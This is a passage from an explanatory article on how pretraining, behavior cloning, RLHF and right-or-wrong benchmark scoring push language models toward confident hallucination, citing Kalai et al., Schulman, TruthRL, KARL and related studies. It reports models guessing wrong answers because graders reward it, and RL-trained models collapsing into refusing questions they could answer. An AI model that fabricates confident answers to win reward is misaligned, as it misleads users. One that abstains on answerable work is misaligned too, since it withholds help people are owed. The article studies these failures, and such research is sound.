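# Does training against graders reward confident falsehood and hallucination?

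## Where hallucinations begin, and what a grader is

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, the lead author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told the model to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

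Researchers disagree about why a model produces a date when it could decline to answer, and much of the disagreement is about scoring. Developers train and test models with graders. A grader is whatever scores an answer, whether an answer key, a program, a person, or another model. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as an error and so favour guessing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had earlier blamed hallucination partly on training models to copy human answers. Other critics see hallucination as one more way of producing whatever an evaluator rewards. These explanations place the cause at different steps in a model's development.

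### From continuing text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a second question, as on an exam sheet.

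Developers then show the model example answers, written by people or by another model, and train it to reproduce them. This is called behavior cloning or supervised fine-tuning. It turns a model that continues text into one that responds to instructions, but the training objective is still prediction, now applied to the example answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective. The model writes its own answers, so nobody has to supply good ones for it to copy. A grader scores these answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored higher, regardless of why they did.

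In practice, developers typically alternate between training techniques and tests until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A test can therefore shape a model even if developers never train on its scores.

### Graders with the answer, and graders without it

In some reinforcement learning, the grader is a program that checks the outcome. It compares the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or runs code against tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

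In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's preferences between answers, or more often from a small network trained to predict those preferences. Usually neither the people nor the network has an answer key. Someone comparing two short biographies of an obscure chemist can see which is fuller, better organised and more assured, but would have to look up the chemist's year of birth to know which biography has it right.

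Whether training rewards falsehood itself depends on whether the grader has the correct answer. If it does, a wrong date scores nothing, though training can still encourage guessing because an invented date is sometimes right. If the grader cannot check the answer and judges by appearance, a wrong date can score every time, provided it looks right.

Real graders do not always fit these categories. Several standard benchmarks have an answer key but use a language model to decide whether a free-form answer matches it, and Kalai and colleagues note that the model may occasionally mark incorrect bluffs as correct. Unit tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A grader's ability to check the particular claim matters more than whether the grader is a person or a machine.

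### Errors before any grader

Base models produce falsehoods even though no grader has ever scored them. One reason is that their training text contains falsehoods, which they reproduce. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors appear even when the training text is error-free.

The proof relates generating text to a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. It divides all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half the test items are valid texts sampled from the distribution behind the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is accepted as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejected otherwise.

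Write M for the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, and G for the share of errors among the texts the model generates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument that appeared in *Nature*, then show that

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, the rate of generated errors is at least twice the error rate in telling valid texts from invalid ones, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability those texts have in the training distribution.

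The proof covers the two mistakes the rule can make. The first is accepting an error because the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model generates this one at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is rejecting a valid text because the model gave it too low a probability. Suppose texts below the threshold make up a fifth of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model also puts about a fifth of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Only a little of that can be on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

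For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below the threshold, so δ is 0 and the rule rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so M = 1/2. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

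### Facts seen once

Nobody can directly count the birthdays and other facts missing from a corpus, but a statistical method of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next item will be one never seen before. That chance is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that have occurred exactly once. For example, a naturalist who has recorded many species only once should expect to find many new ones. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, applied this method to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later papers extended the result to prompts and to abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise refusing to commit to an answer.

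The extended theorem concerns arbitrary facts, where no pattern links one answer to another. Let S be the share of N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, and let |E| now be the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. With a probability of at least 99%,

G ≥ S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Nothing in the training text bears on an unseen birthday, so we can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. No rule fixed beforehand can be expected to beat a coin toss at Is-It-Valid on such questions. M is therefore one half for the unseen share, and doubling it gives the whole share. The term in N matters for small corpora, since it is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 at a hundred million.

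So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share that appears once is used to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the data. The model may have memorised every birthday that appears once and still get the missing ones wrong. Country capitals and Einstein's birthday appear many times, so S is near zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

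Putting "I don't know" into the training text does not remove the problem, since the theorem already covers text that includes such answers. A calibrated model can learn how often the text abstains and still have to guess the rest. The bound is also close to the best possible, because a calibrated model constructed in the same supplement has an error rate of about S. That model memorises every answer it has seen, abstains at the correct rate and otherwise guesses uniformly.

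Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often facts repeated. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate below the once-seen share only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose too. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. Bigram models are much simpler than commercial systems, and although the study also covers fine-tuned language models, it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much hallucination it causes in commercial systems.

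Some familiar hallucinations do not fit the once-seen account. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though most real references should occur many times in a large corpus because authors publicise their books and papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Counting letters is a clearer case. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though no fact was missing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The general inequality covers these cases because M can be high for any reason, but it does not predict them the way the once-seen share predicts errors about birthdays.

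### Calibration, and the way out of the bound

All of this depends on δ being small. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration does not prevent hallucination. A base model that gives ten dates a probability of 10% each, and is right one time in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but whichever date it generates still reads as a flat assertion and is false nine times in ten.

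There is good reason to expect text prediction to produce calibration. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions would reduce the penalty, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The argument is exact for δ, which is the slope of the average penalty as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together, measured at the point of no scaling. If δ is not zero, the model has not reached a minimum.

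The best-known evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI published two histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model assigned to an option was close to the frequency with which that option was correct. Afterwards, the two matched less closely. The pattern has held up in later models. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each open question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while models with later training were often overconfident. However, base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident.

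*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-trained versions. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three models descended from Mistral-7B suggests that preference training causes the worse calibration. The base model and the version trained only with behavior cloning were better calibrated, while the version also trained on preferences was badly calibrated. This is limited evidence from one family of models, but it fits their theory, since behavior cloning keeps the prediction objective and preference training drops it.

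These studies measure kinds of calibration related to δ, but not δ itself, which concerns a single threshold on the probability of whole texts. By the inequality, a model that makes few errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, which is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". But losing calibration helps only when the model does so by abstaining more than its training text did, not by growing overconfident in its guesses.

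A model can avoid errors by abstaining. One that answers "I don't know" to everything gives all its probability to a reply that the training text may hardly ever contain, so δ is close to 1, the right-hand side of the inequality drops to about zero, and the bound no longer rules out a model without errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example of a model that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

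Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Working in the original 2023 setting, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that puts any probability on statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a larger corpus alone does not prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get a new sum right. For arbitrary facts, then, the safe course is to repeat what the training text contained or to abstain.

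Finished products often do neither. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and got three different wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of these was a base model, and neither was the DeepSeek-V3 that gave three birthdays for Kalai. The bound explains why a model would come out of pretraining with a tendency to guess. It doesn't explain why the guessing persists after later training, which could have replaced it with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute that to right-or-wrong scoring, which gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else.

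## Schulman's argument that copying answers teaches invention

John Schulman gave a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, available as Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He made two independent claims: that behavior cloning, which trains a model to copy example answers, teaches it to make things up, and that reinforcement learning can teach it when to admit doubt. More than two years later, Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucination on how models are scored.

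According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman compares what a model holds after pretraining to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. He treats fine-tuning as learning how to read answers off it. If a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", a model that already holds this fact learns only to give the stored fact as its answer.

Suppose the question in another example is what the Han Solo spin-off film is called, and the model has not stored the answer, *Solo*. Although the example answer is correct, training on it can teach the model to produce a film title whenever a question calls for one. If the example answer is wrong and the model has stored the right one, training can teach it to withhold information it has stored.

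The people who write the examples cannot avoid either mistake, because they do not know which facts the model holds. Using a stronger model to write the examples does not help. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, a popular method at the time, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because they hold fewer facts than ChatGPT.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument that same month and narrowed it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. This excludes fiction and tasks such as summarising, where the user supplies the facts. Goldberg writes that when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. It may instead generalise, as developers want it to, but what it then learns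 is to make things up. Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but experiments are needed to find out how much a model memorises and how much it generalises.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran that experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking its top answer and sixteen random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

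The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on held-out questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had absorbed few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. The harm came with longer training. Across all the runs, test accuracy in percent roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned to reproduce, each as a share of the training set. A fully learned set of known facts gives about 44% by this equation, and a fully learned set of unknown facts less than 29%.

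Some of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had known well. On questions that the base model's top answer had got right under every prompt, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

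This is good evidence that the model generalises from unknown examples, though it comes from one model and short questions. It doesn't quite test what Schulman described, because none of these models ever abstained. The experiment therefore measured wrong answers to questions the model could have answered, not answers where it should have admitted ignorance. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues that comes closer. They found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, so it answers confidently if those replies were confident.

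A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected that Schulman's argument depends on fine-tuning leaving the store of facts unchanged. Developers often adjust every weight in the network during fine-tuning, which should add *Solo* to the store just as pretraining would. The results of Gekhman and colleagues resolve much of this objection. After 50 passes through the training data, their models reproduced every training answer, so they had learned the new facts, but by then they were doing worse on other questions. Learning those facts did not supply others the models lacked, and accuracy on unknown facts outside the training set never exceeded 3.2%.

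The same study weakens Schulman's premise that nobody can tell what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the data, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it had answered every question and got 38.8% right. Wrong answers fell from 61% to 21% of all questions, while correct ones fell only from 39% to 34%. Both versions were trained by behavior cloning. Developers who can probe a model 170 times per example can therefore write examples that match what it knows.

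### The InstructGPT figure

Another commenter thought OpenAI's own data contradicted Schulman. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which Schulman co-wrote, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The commenter pointed out that in one of the paper's charts, models trained with behavior cloning made up information less often than either the base model or models trained with RLHF. Someone replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that when the appendix separates them by size, behavior cloning beats RLHF only at the largest, 175 billion parameters.

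The chart's caption confirms the pooling, but the reply is weak because the largest model is the one closest to a commercial product. There are two better reasons not to rely on the chart. It includes tasks such as summarisation, where the user supplies the facts, and Goldberg's version of the argument excludes those. It also does not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The behavior-cloning models had made 16 passes through the example answers, while the RLHF models started from versions that had made only two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

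The paper's results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite popular misconceptions, are more relevant because the model has to answer from its own knowledge. At the largest size, 28% of the base model's answers were true, compared with 52% after behavior cloning and 76% after RLHF. Many of the true answers after behavior cloning were uninformative. The shares of answers that were both true and informative were 25%, 27% and 75%, respectively. These results favour RLHF, but a question such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack tests whether a model repeats a myth, not whether it admits that it doesn't know a fact.

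### When answering pays

Schulman's second claim relies on models having some sense of whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. The calibration of base models supports this. Behavior cloning can teach a model phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure" or "that premise is wrong", but not when to use them, because that depends on what the particular model knows. Reinforcement learning could teach this, since invented answers will mostly lose points.

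How much doubt the model should tolerate depends on the scores. Let a correct answer earn 1, abstention 0 and an error −L. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is more than 0 when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the Han Solo film is called *Solo*. If L is 1, the threshold is 50%, and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. If L is 3, the threshold is 75%, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. If L is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

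*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with L = 1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The paper compared this three-level reward with a two-level one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the two-level reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from the group, whereas the three-level reward pushes it towards abstention. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other training data and added a new method. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on two sets of factual questions. The CRAG results are from *TruthRL*, without retrieved documents, and the Natural Questions results are from *KARL*.

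| Further training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: abstained | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Behavior cloning | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| RL, two-level reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| RL, three-level reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
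| KARL | – | – | – | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

Both studies support Schulman's basic point. Behavior cloning on correct answers eliminated abstention and increased errors. But reinforcement learning with a two-level reward also eliminated abstention, so the improvement comes from rewarding abstention, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Wei and colleagues also tested behavior cloning, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Averaged over four question sets without retrieval, Llama trained this way answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% wrongly, compared with 31.0% and 20.5% when trained with the three-level reward. On a set of school maths problems that neither method had trained on, the cloned model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right and the model trained with the three-level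 reward got 84.6% right. The examples had taught the cloned model to withhold what it knew, as Schulman had warned they could.

Raising the reward for abstaining made the models abstain more often, as expected. With a reward of a, the threshold for answering becomes (L + a)/(1 + L), so at L = 1 rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 also reduced correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

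### Collapse into abstention

Gao and colleagues found the three-level reward much less reliable. After training with it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, answered 11.9% of Natural Questions correctly and abstained on 83.0%, while the original model had answered 23.0% correctly. Llama, trained with the smallest of three batch sizes, soon abstained on every question. Every answer in a group then had the same score, so there were no differences in score for the model to learn from. Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to the early stages of training, when most of the groups that affect abstention contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer.

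Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group of answers. Abstention scores −1, the same as an error, if at least one answer in the group is correct, and 1 if none is. In the first stage of training, they also use a two-level reward on half of the data to build up accuracy. On Natural Questions, this gave more correct answers than the plain three-level reward, but also some additional errors. However, a question that the model gets right even once in a group counts as one it should answer, so the reward encourages guessing on such questions.

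When Gao and colleagues used only the two-level reward in the first stage, instead of the mixture, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage did not restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward. Goldberg anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested first teaching some "I don't know" answers by behavior cloning.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (August 2026) explained mathematically how such a collapse can happen. For example, if L = 4.5, the threshold is 82%. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest would then earn −1.475 on average by answering everything, 0 by abstaining on everything, and 0.225 by answering only the easy half. The last policy is best, but training starts from a model that answers nearly everything and changes it in small steps. The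 large losses on hard questions push the model to answer less, and because the same parameters govern all the questions, it answers fewer easy ones too.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that this penalty may not pull the model back. If s is the probability that the model answers, both the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty contain the factor s(1 − s), so both fade as s approaches 0. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.475 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

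They then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of questions for which answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions that the model was good at, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the hard questions contributed no reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000.

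Many reinforcement learning methods, including the one that Wei and colleagues used, can also change the threshold because they divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. When a group contains one wrong answer and otherwise only abstentions, a larger penalty increases the spread in proportion, so the division cancels the increase. An error then counts the same whether the penalty L is 1 or 4.5. Once answers are rare, the effective threshold is 50%, so with L = 4.5 training rewards answers given at 60% confidence, which the designer meant to discourage.

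Che and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from TruthRL's: TruthRL used L = 1, where this distortion makes no difference, and its retrieved documents may have made it worth answering every question. The second reason fits TruthRL's results with retrieval better than those without. Without retrieval, the model trained with the two-level reward got only 42.8% of CRAG answers right, below the 50% threshold, yet the three-level reward did not lead to complete collapse. Che and colleagues also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and did not test refusals in ordinary prose. Rewarding abstention risks collapse but does not always cause it.

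Their own fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question, and a separate output reports its confidence c, which earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers apply the threshold only once the model is in use. Correct answers must also earn points. Otherwise, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 would average 0.79, while one that deliberately answered wrong and reported 0 would earn 1. With that addition, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with 94% accuracy.

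### What rankings leave out

All these training experiments used short questions with known answers. ChatGPT writes long answers, and Schulman had doubts about his remedy for those. The Decoder reports that he said a long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong, and may contain a single error in a hundred lines of code. The reward model OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful measure of how much better or more correct it was.

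The threshold depends on that measure. If a ranking puts a correct answer above abstention and abstention above an error, L could be any positive number, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A reward model does turn rankings into numbers. For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned scores whose differences reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to another. But people may prefer a correct answer to a slightly wrong one just as consistently as they prefer it to a dangerous one.

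RLHF also rewards only what raters approve of, or in Schulman's words "what's convincing, what sounds right". Later that year, in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the aim and the result. If raters prefer an invented date that sounds right to "I don't know", the ranking puts the error above abstention, so L is negative and guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any level of confidence.

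## Whether right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Guessing can raise a test-taker's score even when the grader has the correct answer and isn't swayed by how an answer looks. Right-or-wrong scoring sets the penalty L at 0, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for every question scored this way, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

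### Why abstaining never wins

Suppose a test-taker doesn't know which answer key the grader holds, but gives each possible key a probability. Under every key, at least one plausible answer earns a point and any form of abstention earns nothing. An answer's expected score is the total probability of the keys that accept it. Since every key accepts at least one answer, these expected scores add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be above zero. That answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

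The proof holds even if the test-taker's beliefs are inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it requires that the answer key never accept an abstention. A few tests break that condition. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, is who probably planted a bomb when two people of different religions fled the scene. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing even when the gain is tiny. In OpenAI's post about the research, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On 10,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring would still rank it above a model that always abstained, which would get none right and none wrong.

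The post also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The *Nature* version of the paper repeats the comparison, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to guess when unsure. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
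| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| *Nature*, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| *Nature*, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the post's figures, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.04 points per error would have cancelled its lead. The *Nature* results suggest that o4-mini led only because it guessed more, since GPT-5-mini came out ahead once both models were told to guess. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly all of the questions it had previously skipped, but fewer than one in ten of those answers were right, so its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions.

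### Nine benchmarks out of ten

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four influential leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (fixes for real software bugs), and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from experts in dozens of fields).

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its marking guide, a reply that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

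Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave a false answer to every question and stated 0% confidence each time would score perfectly on this measure.

Ten tests are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI have both published their own models' results on several of them. Some of the tests matter less to the argument. For example, SWE-bench rewards a model for attempting every repair, but a failed patch is not necessarily a false statement presented as fact.

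### Writing the penalty into the question

Hallucination tests that penalise errors have long existed. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them will help much while the main tests still reward guessing, so they propose changing the main tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a stated threshold. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose t/(1 − t) points.

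This is the earlier threshold formula solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. The preprint lists 2 for the 0.75 target, but the *Nature* version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would already have a higher expected score than abstaining at 67% confidence.

Some exams for people already work this way. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, penalises wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the instructions tell candidates this. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model suited to one penalty will do worse under another. If each question states a confidence target, a single model can do best at every target by abstaining whenever its confidence is below the one stated. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and testers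 can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets.

The *Nature* version extends the idea to "open-rubric" tests, in which the model is told how errors and abstentions are scored, whatever the rule is. The rule could give a reward of t for abstaining and no penalty for errors, which leads to the same decisions as the penalty. It could also be ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, with an instruction to make a best guess.

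Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

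The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because abstaining was pointless there and the safeguard instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. With a penalty of 1 that the questions did not mention, the original safeguard raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.21. An unstated penalty is therefore enough to reward caution, but stating it lets the model adjust its caution to the size of the penalty. The models were not very good at this. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

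Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target. Users may not want a cautious model either. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation that measuring uncertainty would raise costs and that users would soon leave a chatbot that often declined to answer. Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports that Xing was imagining a ChatGPT that said "I don't know" just 30% of the time.

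The safeguard in the experiment does require more computation, since it calls the model three times per question instead of once, but the loss of users is a prediction. Stated targets would reduce the problem, because anyone who wants a best guess could ask for one, as the GPT-5-mini result shows. But if people do prefer confident errors to honest refusals, companies will have a commercial reason to let models guess, however the benchmarks score them.

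### From tests to training

The proof is about test-takers who want the highest score, and it doesn't show how a model comes to behave like one. A leaderboard doesn't adjust a model's weights, and in OpenAI's post Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. They argue that the influence is indirect, because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

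This is plausible, but they don't document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because of its scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so developers must care about more than accuracy.

The argument is much stronger when right-or-wrong scoring is itself the reward in reinforcement learning. In the TruthRL and KARL experiments, models trained with this reward stopped abstaining on factual questions.

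Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect in maths. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, including maths problems with a necessary number missing. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets, to 16% or less.

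Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the same test set, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79%, up from 0% after ordinary training. A smaller maths model declined only 4%, and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to refuse. On solvable problems, accuracy mostly fell by five points or less, though three of the models lost seven to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. As in the TruthRL experiments, the results depended on whether abstaining ever earned a reward.

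Adding unanswerable problems does not stop the reward from favouring guesses on solvable ones. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that its best answer is right with probability p. Its expected reward is u for abstaining and p for answering. If it is certain that the problem has an answer but only 5% sure what the answer is, guessing still has the higher expected reward.

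It is also unclear how well the models learned to tell when to abstain. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the model may have become reluctant to answer any factual question.

### Training a model to follow a stated target

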